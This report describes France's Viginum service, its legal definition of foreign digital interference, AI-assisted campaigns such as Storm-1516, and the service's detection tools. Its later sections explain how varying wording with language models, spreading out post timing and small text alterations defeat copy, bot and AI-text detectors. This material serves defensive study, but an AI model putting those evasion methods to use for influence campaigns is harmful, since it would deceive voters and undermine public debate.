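# Viginum, AI-generated influence campaigns, and France's AI security institute INESIA

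## What Viginum is and what counts as foreign digital interference

Viginum is the French government service that looks for foreign manipulation of online public debate. Its name is short for *Service de vigilance et de protection contre les ingérences numériques étrangères*, the service for vigilance and protection against foreign digital interference. The government created it in July 2021 within the Secrétariat général de la défense et de la sécurité nationale (SGDSN), the Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security. Viginum's analysts examine public posts, accounts and websites to find out whether a foreign actor is involved in a campaign and what technical means are used to spread it. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, has become a common tool in such campaigns. The SGDSN also helps steer INESIA, a separate national institute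 for AI evaluation and security.

### The service and its parent body

The SGDSN traces its history to 1906 and does much of its work by coordinating ministries. It chairs the commission that examines arms exports, prepares for national crises, protects defence secrets and houses the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Its *Viginum* page lists the protection of public debate and the evaluation of AI as separate missions. Viginum is one of the SGDSN's smaller parts. The *Rapport d’activité 2024* shows that it had 56 staff at the end of 2024, compared with 696 at ANSSI.

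In an early 2025 interview with The Record, *Focus on Elon Musk’s algorithms, not his words, says France’s disinformation agency*, Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, traced the service's origins to a series of crises. In 2017 attackers stole emails from a presidential campaign team, and an information operation then used slightly altered versions of them. France responded with two laws, published in December 2018, that mainly covered election periods. It decided to set up a permanent investigative service after a terrorist murdered the schoolteacher Samuel Paty. Dhiver said the killing set off an information operation in which foreign actors spread accusations of Islamophobia against France. Stéphane Bouillon, who then headed the SGDSN, appeared before parliament on 3 June 2021, and the government adopted Viginum's founding decree on 13 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted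 decree establishing the French agency to fight foreign disinformation (Viginum)*.

Viginum has grown since 2024, though published staff counts differ slightly. Dhiver told deputies on 20 May 2026 that it had 65 full-time equivalent posts, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 69* (2026); a deputy at the same hearing put the 2025 figure at 42. A month later, Paquette (2026), in *Ingérences étrangères*, reported 61 posts, an operating budget of €3.6 million (up from €2.5 million in 2025) and another €6 million for rent and salaries. The service had also obtained six new posts and an extra €1 million, mainly for training and public information, and part of the money was for AI tools to detect campaigns. Marc-Antoine Brillant, the head of Viginum, had told a parliamentary committee that he did not necessarily need large resources, because a bigger service risks becoming more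 rigid. Paquette put the likely maximum at 85 to 90 people.

Soon afterwards, on 3 September 2026, the news agency AFP reported that Brillant himself would leave in the autumn to launch a counter-interference agency with the communications group Havas (Boursorama, *A sept mois de la présidentielle, départ du patron de la lutte*, 2026). The first round of the presidential election was then seven months away. It is unclear who has taken over from him.

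### Four criteria

The decree of 13 July 2021 tasks Viginum with detecting and characterising foreign digital interference. Characterising an operation means showing that it meets all four criteria of the legal definition, which Viginum (2025) sets out in its activity report for 2024.

A foreign state or non-state entity must be involved, directly or indirectly. Dhiver called this the essential condition of the service's mandate. Involvement is indirect when, for example, a foreign sponsor works through contractors, front associations or local subsidiaries. Asked about this grey area, she told the Assemblée nationale that analysts look for whoever first published the material, then for the first account that passed it on. They then trace the intermediaries and technical infrastructure back as far as they can.

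The content must be manifestly inaccurate or misleading, such as a counterfeit news site or a doctored email. Harsh opinions about French policy do not qualify, and the word "manifestly" seems to exclude claims on which informed people still disagree.

Under the decree, distribution must be artificial or automated, massive, and deliberate. Typical means are fake accounts run by software or people, influencers paid without disclosure, and floods of posts meant to push a message up a platform's rankings. An intention to spread material in this way is enough, so a campaign that hardly anyone saw can still qualify.

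Finally, the operation must threaten the fundamental interests of the nation, though the harm need only be potential. Dhiver noted that French law defines these interests broadly enough to include scientific and economic ones. The decree singles out interference that could distort what voters learn before presidential, parliamentary, senatorial and European elections and referendums, and it has Viginum pass useful information to the authorities that oversee them. Municipal elections are not on that list, but the general definition is not limited to particular elections, and Viginum investigated operations around the municipal vote of March 2026.

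Dhiver told The Record that conduct counts for much more than content in Viginum's daily work, since a state agency should not rule on what is right or wrong: "We are not the Ministry of Truth." This describes the method fairly but slightly overstates the law, because the decree keeps a test of content. Viginum therefore cannot avoid judging truth altogether, and can only limit itself to clear cases and put most of its effort into the other evidence.

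That effort goes into what Viginum calls a *mode opératoire informationnel*, or information manipulation set in English, which is a cluster of technical traces and behaviours consistent enough to treat as one continuing operation. The traces may be domain names registered in the same way, shared servers, or groups of accounts that always post in the same order. Analysts can follow a set before they know who runs it. They can also keep following it when its message changes from one week to the next, whereas they would lose track of it if they monitored only narratives. Dhiver said that knowledge of the infrastructure sometimes lets the service spot new websites before their operators start promoting them. A case from 2024 supports her account, at least on speed. The operators of Portal Kombat, a network of pro-Russian sites, registered 31 new sites between 20 and 26 April, and Viginum published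 a report on 29 April. The service followed 11 such sets in 2024 and several dozen by May 2026.

### What the service may collect

Following accounts at this scale involves handling personal data, which is governed by a separate decree of 7 December 2021. The decree allows Viginum to automatically collect and analyse only publicly accessible content from platforms with more than five million unique visitors a month in France. Content still counts as public if users must open an account to see it, but not if someone must approve their access, as with closed groups and private messaging services.

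The list of platforms is public and exhaustive. In the 2024 report it had 16 entries, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Telegram, YouTube, Twitter (now X), the Google and Bing search engines and the French forum Jeuxvideo.com. Bluesky was not on the list, but the same report describes a campaign that had spread there. The report could probably cover it because the decree restricts automated collection but leaves analysts free to read public sites. They do this in the observation phase that must come before any collection. They then set technical criteria for what to gather, and the collection must be proportionate and limited in time. Viginum may not use facial recognition or identify people by their voices. It must delete the data once it has used them, and within four months at most.

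An ethics and scientific committee oversees this work. At the end of 2024 it had eight members and was headed by Jean-Luc Sauron, a member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The others included a magistrate, a former diplomat, two journalists, a board member of Arcom (the regulator for broadcasting and online platforms) and a computer scientist who chaired the national committee on digital ethics. The committee receives every analytical note Viginum produces and regular information on data collection, and it publishes an annual report. It answers to the secretary-general of the SGDSN, who is also Viginum's superior, though Dhiver described it as independent. Its only formal power over Viginum is to make recommendations, so its leverage comes from its full access and its public report.

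### From detection to response

Viginum's analysts start by identifying activity in the online debate that looks inauthentic. In 2024 they detected 259 inauthentic phenomena and linked 174 of them to foreign digital interference. The others, about a third, either did not meet the legal threshold or could not be shown to meet it.

Viginum detects and characterises foreign digital interference. It also does part of what French officials call technical imputation, which uses open sources to tie an operation to particular companies, people or infrastructure. Its job does not include attribution, the finding that a given state or sponsor is responsible. Dhiver told the Assemblée nationale that the service hands its evidence to partners, including intelligence agencies, which have means it lacks. The exchange takes place in COLMI, an interministerial committee that the SGDSN coordinates. The committee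 met nine times in 2024.

Officials above Viginum's level decide collectively whether to tell the public about an operation, and the decision is political. Most operations reach only small audiences, and a government announcement can give them a larger one. Dhiver said that officials therefore look at the risk of short-term impact, above all in the physical world. In May 2024 they chose to expose an Azerbaijani network that was amplifying images accusing French police of killing independence supporters in New Caledonia. Dhiver knew of no real method for measuring long-term impact.

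Responsibility for the response is spread even more widely. The foreign ministry answers false claims abroad and can denounce an operation through diplomatic channels, while the armed forces ministry runs offensive information operations in support of the military. EU governments can impose sanctions. The cybersecurity outlet INCYBER reported that by 21 April 2026 an EU sanctions regime against destabilising Russian activities, including information manipulation, covered 69 individuals and 19 entities. Viginum reports fake accounts to the platforms, which decide whether to act under their terms of use. It also supplies evidence to Arcom and the European Commission, which enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. In one study supplied as evidence, it found that 80% of political adverts on Meta's platforms were not labelled as political.

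In February 2026 the government updated Viginum's decree and added informing the public to its tasks. The service now runs an academy that trains journalists, teachers and civil society groups.

### The definition in four cases

Viginum has no mandate to monitor French actors. If French citizens invent a false story and spread it through hundreds of fake accounts, the case falls outside its remit because no foreign actor is involved, even though the content is misleading, the distribution is artificial and the harm may be serious. The position is less clear when French citizens pass on a story that a foreign operation planted. A deputy asked Dhiver about this, who replied that domestic relays are not the core of the analysis. In other words, the foreign operation still meets the definition, and Viginum is more interested in tracing its source than in everyone who shared the story.

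A foreign state broadcaster that makes false claims under its own name is plainly foreign, but on the decree's wording it falls outside the definition because open broadcasting is not artificial distribution. The foreign ministry deals with material like this, replying through its embassies and through French Response, an account it launched on X in September 2025. Emmanuel Lebrun-Damiens, the ministry's head of communications, told the same hearing that authentic accounts in English-speaking Africa had suggested, before a summit in Nairobi, that France was planning coups. The classification changes once somebody disguises the source or inflates the audience, as Portal Kombat did by reposting Russian news agencies and pro-Russian social media accounts in bulk on sites that posed as news portals.

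The third case, a real one, involves Elon Musk, the owner of X, who used the platform to support the German far-right party AfD before the election of February 2025. The Record asked Dhiver whether his false posts about European politics met the threshold. She answered that Musk has every right to comment, but that she was concerned about possible manipulation of X's algorithm to raise or lower the visibility of content. She placed such manipulation under the Digital Services Act, which makes it a matter first for platform regulators, with Viginum giving Arcom technical help under an agreement signed in July 2024. One could argue that a hidden boost is itself artificial, massive and deliberate distribution, and so belongs under the 2021 decree.

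A foreign firm that runs fake accounts for money can meet every criterion, because the decree covers non-state entities whatever their motive. Some firms sell interference to clients. During the 2026 municipal elections, Viginum found a private company in Israel operating a network of domains and accounts against the left-wing party La France insoumise. Open sources did not reveal who, if anyone, had paid for it, and few people saw the material. Other actors want traffic. In December 2025, a young man in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated video of a supposed coup in France to advertise his video-making services. It drew more than 12 million views according to INCYBER and more than 17 million according to Dhiver. Brillant said the man had wanted to make money, not to destabilise France, yet the video still met the definition. Viginum considers motive later, when it decides which of a growing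 number of such operations deserve its analysts' time. Ordinary commercial spam, such as fake accounts that sell sunglasses, falls outside the definition because it does not threaten the nation's fundamental interests.

The use of AI is not one of the criteria. The case against Portal Kombat rested on mass copying and concealed ownership, and did not depend on AI-generated images. A convincing fake video of a minister is outside Viginum's remit if a French prankster made it and posted it alone. Lebrun-Damiens told deputies how quickly Iran had produced and circulated viral AI videos during the Iranian crisis of 2026. To classify those videos as foreign digital interference, Viginum's analysts would still have to show artificial distribution and a potential harm to French interests. The use of AI can, however, be evidence for two of the criteria. A fabricated speech is manifestly misleading,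 and hundreds of machine-written variants of one comment suggest automated distribution.

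## AI-generated content in the campaigns Viginum has documented

In early 2025 Viginum published a report on how AI changes the work of running and investigating influence campaigns. The European External Action Service (EEAS), which is the EU's diplomatic service, contributed to the report, along with Swedish, Canadian and British officials and two fact-checking organisations. Viginum's analysts had seen foreign actors increasingly use generative AI since 2022. The report covers only uses of AI that leave traces in open sources. It excludes, for example, the use of machine learning to choose a campaign's audience, because outsiders can rarely see it.

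### Text, images and video in the 2025 report

Viginum's main example of AI-written text comes from 2024, around the Paris Olympics. Accounts on X and Tumblr posted about a hundred messages telling nearly the same story, very probably written by an AI model. Viginum concluded that the accounts very probably belonged to Spamouflage, a pro-Beijing network that the research company Graphika first described in 2019. Hardly anyone reacted to the posts, which Viginum attributed to the accounts' small followings. The security firm CyberCX found a comparable network on X, also in 2024. Its operators had left the words "As an AI language model" at the start of their posts, which also reached almost nobody.

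RRN, a pro-Russian operation also known as Doppelgänger, used AI to write whole articles, which several of its fake news sites published. The operators bought targeted advertising to attract French readers. AI also improved the operation's translations, which helped the sites rank higher in search engines. Viginum gave no audience figures for the articles.

Viginum judged that campaigns used AI-generated images mostly to illustrate a story with something striking or symbolic, and seldom to pass off an invented scene as real. Most of the Spamouflage images were drawings and caricatures. Some images of this kind reach a large audience. The Swedish broadcaster SVT investigated two ultra-conservative trolling accounts on X, one with several hundred thousand followers, that regularly posted AI images and drew several million views at little cost.

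Viginum considered convincing fake video marginal at the time, because making it took several AI tools plus editing and subtitling, and it was probably harder to spread. Journalists uncovered both cases that Viginum described in detail. On 13 February 2024, France 24's investigative unit, Les Observateurs, exposed a doctored report in which one of the channel's presenters appeared to say that Ukrainian intelligence had planned to murder Emmanuel Macron and blame Russia. The lips did not match the words and the voice sounded robotic. That December, The Insider, a Russian-language investigative outlet, described videos from Matriochka, a pro-Russian operation that Viginum had documented in June. The videos used cloned voices of academics at prestigious universities to make them appear to call for an end to sanctions on Russia. Some of the academics confirmed that they had not said this.

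Canadian officials also described a Spamouflage case from 2023. The campaign used deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice, to accuse dozens of members of parliament of crimes and ethical breaches. Bots posted thousands of comments repeating the accusations under the politicians' posts. The officials thought the effect on the politicians was probably small.

### Storm-1516 and the campaigns in Africa

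Viginum's later investigations describe campaigns that combined AI with older methods, and some that made no visible use of AI. The most detailed investigation covers Storm-1516, a Russian information manipulation set active since at least August 2023. France denounced it on 6 May 2025 in the Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), and the SGDSN released Viginum's analysis of 77 operations the same day. Of these, 35 aimed to discredit Ukraine, and at least 20 targeted elections in Europe and the United States.

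Storm-1516's operators appear to have used AI-made voices and faces since February 2024 at the latest. Before then, the supposed whistleblowers in their videos were actors who hid their faces. With a synthetic face, the false witness could look into the camera. In October 2024 they released fabricated testimony against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for US vice-president. The man on screen had the name and features of a real former pupil at the school where Walz had taught, and the features may have been taken from photographs on social media. The operators rarely cloned politicians' voices, but they did so in three recordings of an invented telephone call that implicated Barack Obama in the attempt on Donald Trump's life.

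Even so, Viginum estimated that the operators had recruited people for more than half of the operations, to record a voice-over, play a whistleblower or act in a staged scene. One French-speaking man appeared in three operations, twice in Paris and once in the ski resort of Courchevel. Ordinary editing was enough for other fakes, such as the invoice for a €4.5 million Bugatti that Ukraine's first lady had supposedly bought. Quality varied, and many of the actors read out a text in a strong accent.

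Some of the evidence about AI came from sources other than Viginum. The Washington Post, using documents from a European intelligence service, reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had helped one operator obtain a server for generating text and deepfakes. Ukrainian intelligence also claims that a GRU unit paid for the AI tools, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. Viginum confirmed that CopyCop, a network of fake sites whose operators take part in Storm-1516, registered over a hundred domain names before the German election of February 2025. The German fact-checkers Correctiv found that more than 100 fake German-language sites were created for Storm-1516 with the help of AI, according to EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate*.

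AI was more central to the covert side of African Initiative, a Russian news agency founded in September 2023. Viginum, the EEAS and the British foreign ministry published a joint report on the agency on 12 June 2025 (EEAS, *African initiative*, 2025). In *AI-Freak*, Viginum's head of operations, Letoqueux, gave the name AI-Freak to the manipulation set associated with the agency. Its operators ran sites that posed as news outlets and filled them with AI-made text, images and video. They targeted French-speaking Africans, according to the Brussels Times' *French agency denounces Russian disinformation initiative in Africa*. The sites drew few views and had been inactive since December, according to Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*. The agency's open activity did better, with 70,000 Telegram subscribers according to Euronews (2025).

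Viginum's *GlobUs*, made public in October 2026, investigates a Russian non-state structure active in Cameroon and the Republic of the Congo. Its summary does not mention AI, and press accounts of GlobUs also describe methods that do not require it. *Globus au Cameroun* (Onana, 2026) reports that the network placed pro-Russian stories in three Cameroonian media outlets. h.ua's *Франція викрила російську мережу GlobUs, що пропагує окупацію України в Африці* (2026) also lists bloggers, political figures, three Telegram channels with more than 75,000 subscribers in total, and a film about the Donbas that an African television channel broadcast in three languages. These accounts do not rule out the use of AI in production, but they show that the network reached its audience through people and outlets that already had a following.

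### The French elections

On 5 February 2026, Storm-1516 targeted French politics again with a story on a fake news site linking Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The story appeared under the name and photograph of a real reporter at Le Parisien, which made it credible whether or not AI wrote the text. It had more than a million views by the time the site went offline later that day, according to The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026).

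The municipal elections followed in March. Viginum's case against the Israeli company that targeted La France insoumise did not depend on how the company had made its material. When Viginum reported on the protection of elections in June, the coverage gave prominence to the threat of hired operators, which is a worry about who runs campaigns more than how they produce content. Antipov (2026), in the Russian trade press article *Выборы еще не начались, а боты уже тут*, described digital mercenaries offering turnkey campaigns and officials who feared something larger for the presidential race.

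Fakes aimed at presidential candidates appeared that summer. The best documented is a deepfake video about Raphaël Glucksmann, a member of the European Parliament, which imitated the French outlet Blast and made accusations against two journalists, Edwy Plenel and Glucksmann's partner, Léa Salamé. *Après un deepfake visant Raphaël Glucksmann, le parquet ouvre une enquête* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the video was attributed to Storm-1516 and that Paris prosecutors had opened an inquiry on 6 August. According to 24matins' *Glucksmann dénonce une manœuvre russe autour de la campagne 2027* (2026), Glucksmann said the SGDSN had warned him of an attack linked to the GRU, and an unnamed security source confirmed that the authorities had detected it. Pro-Russian actors also targeted the former prime ministers Édouard Philippe and Gabriel Attal. The press covered all this widely, but very few people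 saw the fakes directly, as RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) points out.

### "Evolution" or "revolution"?

In its 2025 report, Viginum cautiously concluded that AI had so far been more an "evolution" than a "revolution" in information manipulation. AI lets campaigns produce far more content at lower cost, but Viginum considered distribution the main obstacle, and AI had not yet solved the problem of reaching new audiences. It added that crude fakes could do as much harm as sophisticated ones, and that no new operating method seemed to have appeared.

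Later evidence strongly supports the point about cost. The EEAS counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found AI in 147 of them, a reported rise of 259%. That implies AI was found in about 41 of the 505 incidents it examined for 2024, so the share involving AI rose from roughly 8% to 27%. This is a large increase, but nearly three-quarters of the 2025 incidents still showed no sign of AI. The EEAS does not select incidents at random, and some of the rise may come from investigators getting better at spotting AI.

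Viginum's remark about the cost of fake video is out of date. By the end of 2025, the young man in Burkina Faso had made his viral video of a coup in France without state backing.

His success also complicates the claim about distribution, because he reached a huge audience without a network of fake accounts. Most of the other evidence supports Viginum. Spamouflage and the African Initiative sites had few readers despite producing plenty of content. Storm-1516's operators put much of their effort into distribution. They used throwaway accounts to launch 45 of the 77 operations, and Viginum believes they paid influencers and foreign media to carry others. The Macron–Epstein story shows how widely these methods can spread a story, as does a false story about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, which drew at least 2.3 million views from a single post, according to The Ukrainian Week.

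The campaign around Romania's 2024 presidential election is even stronger evidence, because it worked by manipulating TikTok's recommendation system and AI-generated content was not central to it. Romania's constitutional court annulled the election in December 2024, after Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, had won the first round. Viginum's report on the case, also from early 2025, described how coordinated accounts filled TikTok comment sections with his name. Influencers took money to post videos with matching hashtags, and some of them did not know whom they were helping.

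Still, production and distribution are less separate than Viginum's argument implies, because cheap production gives a group more chances for a fake to spread. If each fake has a 1% chance of taking off, a group that makes ten has about a 10% chance of at least one success, while a group that makes 300 has about a 95% chance. This calculation assumes that each fake succeeds or fails independently, which is not true of real fakes, and platforms may catch a group that posts too much. But the number of hits can grow even if the average audience stays low, and one hit may be all an operator needs before an election.

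Viginum had good examples of crude fakes. In October 2023, about 250 stencilled Stars of David appeared on walls in and around Paris, and inauthentic accounts then spread genuine photographs of them. Viginum also cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had looked at 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation "is not an AI problem", largely because people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Storm-1516 likewise used forged invoices and amateur actors. These cases show that influence campaigns don't need AI, but they leave open whether it makes a given fake more persuasive. The synthetic faces in Storm-1516's videos suggest that its operators thought it did.

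The claim that AI had produced no new method was already doubtful when Viginum made it, because the EEAS had described a possible exception in the same report. Weeks before Moldova's October 2024 referendum on joining the EU, the fugitive politician Ilan Shor promoted a Telegram chatbot that offered users money for tasks such as persuading others to vote no. The EEAS knew of no earlier use of such a chatbot in a democratic European election, though it could be seen as vote-buying with a new interface. The spread of propaganda through chatbots' answers may be a better example of a new method, because it reaches people through a machine they trust. Some chatbots, for instance, have cited Portal Kombat's sites.

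"Evolution" therefore still fairly describes most campaigns that Viginum has exposed, because their operators impersonate media outlets and pay for reach much as they did before. The term describes fake video less well, because fake video has developed faster than Viginum expected.

### What views measure, and the cost of publicity

Much of this argument relies on view counts, which are weak evidence of effect. A view means that a platform displayed something, perhaps to a bot, to someone outside France, or several times to the same person. It does not show that anyone believed the claim, and a like may come from someone who already held that opinion. To measure an effect, researchers would need to know what the same people would have thought or done without the campaign, and they cannot learn that from platform figures. Viginum acknowledged that academics have no agreed method for this and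 that public counters give only a partial picture of exposure, so it writes about the "risk of impact". In *Guerre en Ukraine*, Viginum judged that the Russian campaigns it covers had relatively limited reach, which makes a large effect less likely but does not rule one out.

Viginum mentions the researcher Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale, which tries to avoid this problem by tracking where a story spreads. An operation rates higher as it moves to new communities and platforms, then into mainstream media or celebrities' posts, and highest if it provokes a policy response or a call to violence. A fake with only 500 views can therefore rate higher if a newspaper repeats it as true.

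A fake story also matters, in a different way, if newspapers report it as false. RTL's *Les ingérences russes s'invitent dans la campagne de 2027* (2026) examines some critics' objection that publicising the attacks on the 2027 candidates was counterproductive. If hardly anyone saw the fakes directly, most people who know the accusations against Glucksmann probably learned of them from the coverage. Matriochka's operators even sought such attention by sending fakes to journalists and fact-checkers with requests to verify them. But readers of the coverage also learn that the story is false and who is suspected of making it, which may help them with the next one. The objection is persuasive against headlines that repeat an obscure accusation, but much less so against a report like the one on Storm-1516, which appeared after most of the operations it describes and gave platforms and journalists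 domain names and accounts to look for.

Publicity about deepfakes also makes it easier for politicians to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, because people know that convincing fakes exist. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Viginum cited experiments by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who showed more than 15,000 American adults real political scandals followed by invented denials. Calling the scandal fake raised support for the politician when participants read about it, but mostly did not when they watched it on video. That difference may shrink as voters learn how easy video has become to forge.

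## How Viginum detects copied, automated and AI-generated content

Viginum has had a data team, the Datalab, since it opened in 2021. The team helps investigators handle large collections of posts, publishes papers on its methods and has released free software since 2025. It runs its models on Viginum's own servers in France.

Analysts examining suspicious posts may want to know whether someone copied the text, whether software runs the accounts, and whether AI produced the content. The answers can differ, though people often confuse the questions. A paid worker may paste one human-written message into fifty accounts, a bot may repost genuine news articles, and someone may use a chatbot to tidy up a complaint and then post it once. Copying and automation bear directly on the legal definition, which requires artificial or automated, massive and deliberate distribution. The same message on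 fifty accounts that pretend to be unrelated suggests artificial distribution, and undeclared bots are automated by definition. Knowing that AI produced an item does not show how it spread.

### Measuring how close two posts are

*Unmasking information manipulation* (Richard, Giordani and colleagues, 2023) describes the Datalab's method for finding duplicates. The simplest kind is copy-pasta, the same or nearly the same text posted many times. An operator can also reword or translate a message, and a search for identical text misses both. The method therefore measures how far apart posts are in meaning, language and spelling, and the team calls it 3-delta after these three distances.

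The program first removes links and mentions of other users, and drops posts under 30 letters as too short to be worth copying. It compares posts only between different accounts, so it ignores repeats within a single account.

A language model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, then turns each post into an embedding of 512 numbers. One can picture the embedding as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. The encoder trained on more than a billion question-and-answer pairs in 16 languages, and posts with the same meaning tend to give arrows that point the same way, even if one is in Spanish and the other in English. The distance in meaning is the angle between two arrows, divided by 180 degrees:

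Δ = (1/π) × arccos( E₁·E₂ / (‖E₁‖ ‖E₂‖) )

E₁ and E₂ are the two embeddings. The distance is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. In the team's tests, the best cut-off was 0.33, an angle of about 59 degrees.

If two posts are close in meaning but in different languages, the program labels them a translation. If they are close in meaning and in the same language, it counts the letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one post into the other, and divides by the length of the longer post. It labels the posts copy-pasta if the result is 0.31 or less, and rewording if it is higher. The comparison ignores emojis, punctuation, spaces and capitalization.

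Suppose one account posts "The minister hid the report on water prices" (36 letters), and three other accounts post the messages below. The letter distances are calculated from the texts, but the distances in meaning are illustrative.

| Later post | Distance in meaning | Letter distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BREAKING! The minister hid the report on water prices" | 0.05 | 8 of 44 letters, or 0.18 | Copy-pasta |
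| "Why is the minister keeping that study of household water bills secret from us?" | 0.17 | At least 29 of 65 letters, or about 0.45 | Rewording |
| "Le ministre a caché le rapport sur le prix de l'eau" | 0.10 | Not needed | Translation |

To test the method, the team took 300 short texts (English tweets about disasters, French book reviews and news headlines), had ChatGPT write copies and rewordings, and had the translation service DeepL translate them. This gave 12,000 pairs, a quarter of them unrelated. With the 0.33 cut-off, 99.2% of the matches the program reported were real, and it found 99.2% of all the real matches. It then labelled over 98% of the translations correctly, but only a little over 93% of the copy-pasta and rewordings. Some of those errors involved pairs that a person could have put in either category.

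Real collections contain a much higher proportion of unrelated pairs. The team next tried the method on tweets from accounts that Twitter had removed in 2021 for spreading the Venezuelan government's messages. After cleaning, 21,071 tweets remained, or about 222 million possible pairs. A false-match rate of 1% would give more than two million false matches. To reduce these, the team tightened the cut-off for meaning to 0.2, or 36 degrees, and accepted that it would miss some looser rewordings.

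It found that 177 of 239 accounts had duplicated each other's posts, and most of them fell into two groups. One group of 17 accounts copied and translated messages defending the businessman Alex Saab. The other group of 152 accounts copied and reworded posts about Mexican politicians, alcoholic drinks and the television series *The Walking Dead*. Outside researchers had already identified the same two groups from mentions and hashtags, which supports the method. But Twitter had removed all these accounts before the test, so the result does not show how often the method would flag ordinary people who share a petition or a slogan.

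Other researchers have since used embeddings on a larger scale. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025), a study of accounts on X that spread misinformation in India, grouped 514,958 tweets into 172,589 clusters. A manual check of 200 clusters found only genuine duplicates. Images are harder to match because people crop and recolour them. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) reports that a similar comparison of images found 64% of exact copies, and 48% when slightly altered copies were included.

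### The free version

Anyone can run the method with Viginum's *D3lta* (2024), a software library that the service released for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its licence allows almost any reuse. The 2019 encoder is still the default, but users can substitute a newer one, and the documentation gives an example. It is unclear which encoder Viginum uses today.

The program can also match sentences that contradict each other. In a sample run in the documentation, it labels "Les chats sont gris" (cats are grey) and "Les chats ne sont pas gris" (cats are not grey) as copy-pasta, because the second adds only five letters. A fact-checker's correction could be put in the same cluster as the false claim, so someone still has to read the posts.

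It is also unclear who uses D3lta in investigations. Viginum's entry in the government's catalogue of public code lists 68 bookmarks and eight copies by other programmers, which suggest interest but don't show that anyone uses the tool. The last recorded change to the code was in July 2025.

### Bots, topics and videos

Simple rules can catch bots that post at fixed times or at a steady rate. To find less obvious bots on X, the Datalab built a classifier that examines an account's followers and the accounts it follows, presumably because an operator can vary a bot's posts more easily than give it a normal network.

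In 2024 Brokate, Richard, Giordani and Liénard, all from the Datalab, published *SWATTING Spambots*, a paper on detecting malicious bots on X in real time. The team's method for spotting trending topics draws on this work. It looks for statistical anomalies and does not need AI. The Datalab also uses Ben Nimmo's simple measure of how much accounts have artificially amplified a hashtag.

Language models can improve bot detection, but they can also help bots evade it. *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) found that specially trained models beat the best existing detectors by up to 9.1%, but that using models to rewrite a bot's posts and account details cut the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%.

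Much of the Datalab's other AI work helps analysts decide what to read. Topic models use embeddings to group texts on the same subject, and another program picks out posts that mention France or a French town. For videos, the team combined models that transcribe the soundtrack, translate and summarise it, and group the results by topic. An investigator with hundreds of TikTok videos can then choose which to watch. This approach ignores the picture, so it would miss a false caption on a silent clip. In early 2025 Viginum named Whisper as an option for transcription, and Llama and Mistral 7B for summaries. These models are now old, and it is unclear whether the team still uses them.

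### Why AI detectors raise so many false alarms

Viginum warned in its 2025 report that AI-content detectors generally perform differently depending on the type of content, so users often have to try several on one item. To make this easier, Viginum and PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital platforms, invited researchers to build an open "meta-detector" for the public. They planned to base it on realistic examples from influence campaigns. The work has separate public repositories for text and images, PEReN's *generated-text-detection* and its *generated-image-detection* (2024). Combining detectors should help only if they make different mistakes.

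Many text detectors work because language models tend to produce likely words. They use a language model to measure how predictable a text's words are, and treat predictable text as machine-made. The researcher Matthieu Dubois explains that the first detectors used a simple cut-off, which still works on basic models but is less reliable with newer ones. Binoculars, which Viginum gave as an example, compares the results of two language models.

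*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine text detectors, each set to flag about 1% of unaltered human texts. In one collection, Binoculars did best, catching 74% of the machine-written texts, while four of the nine caught less than a quarter. Short texts, which matter most on social media, were especially difficult for some detectors. One version of Fast-DetectGPT caught 72% of longer texts but only 32% at 50 words, and RADAR wrongly flagged 61% of human texts of that length. Binoculars performed about as well on short texts as on longer ones. Small alterations that a reader might not notice also caused large errors, although cleaning the text first corrected some of them. The machine texts in the second collection came from models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the detectors may do worse on text from current models. The test did not cover images, sound or video.

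When few posts are synthetic, most of the posts that even a good detector flags can be human-written. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 posts are AI-generated, and that a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 synthetic posts and 4,900 of the 98,000 others, so only 27% of the 6,700 flagged posts are synthetic. With the figures for Binoculars (74% caught, 1% wrongly flagged), there would be 1,480 correct flags and 980 false ones, so 60% would be correct.

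The same detector is far more useful on a cluster that analysts already suspect. If half the posts in the cluster are synthetic, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 95% of the posts it flags will be synthetic. So it makes sense to look for copying and automation first, and to use AI detectors afterwards to find out how the operators work. Richard and colleagues took a similar approach in 2023. They doubted that anyone could reliably tell whether a single message came from AI, and preferred to look for groups of messages with the same meaning.

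### When AI rewrites every message

Copied text can still help detect propaganda accounts. EPFL's *First propaganda detection mechanism for Telegram* (2025) describes a program that recognises propaganda from a single comment with a hit rate of 97.6%, because propaganda accounts keep reposting the same wording. An operator can avoid this repetition at almost no cost by using a language model to vary the wording.

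In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detection methods by adding fictional AI-written campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. A search for identical text found every copied campaign, but did no better than chance once each channel posted its own version. A search for simultaneous posts failed when the channels spread their posts over six hours, and a search for shared links was useless when the posts had none.

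Matching by meaning, the approach behind 3-delta, worked much better. When each campaign channel posted the campaign's message four times a day, at least 87% of the channels ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. This held even if half of the campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when they each posted one vaguely worded message a day, at most one of the ten channels ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

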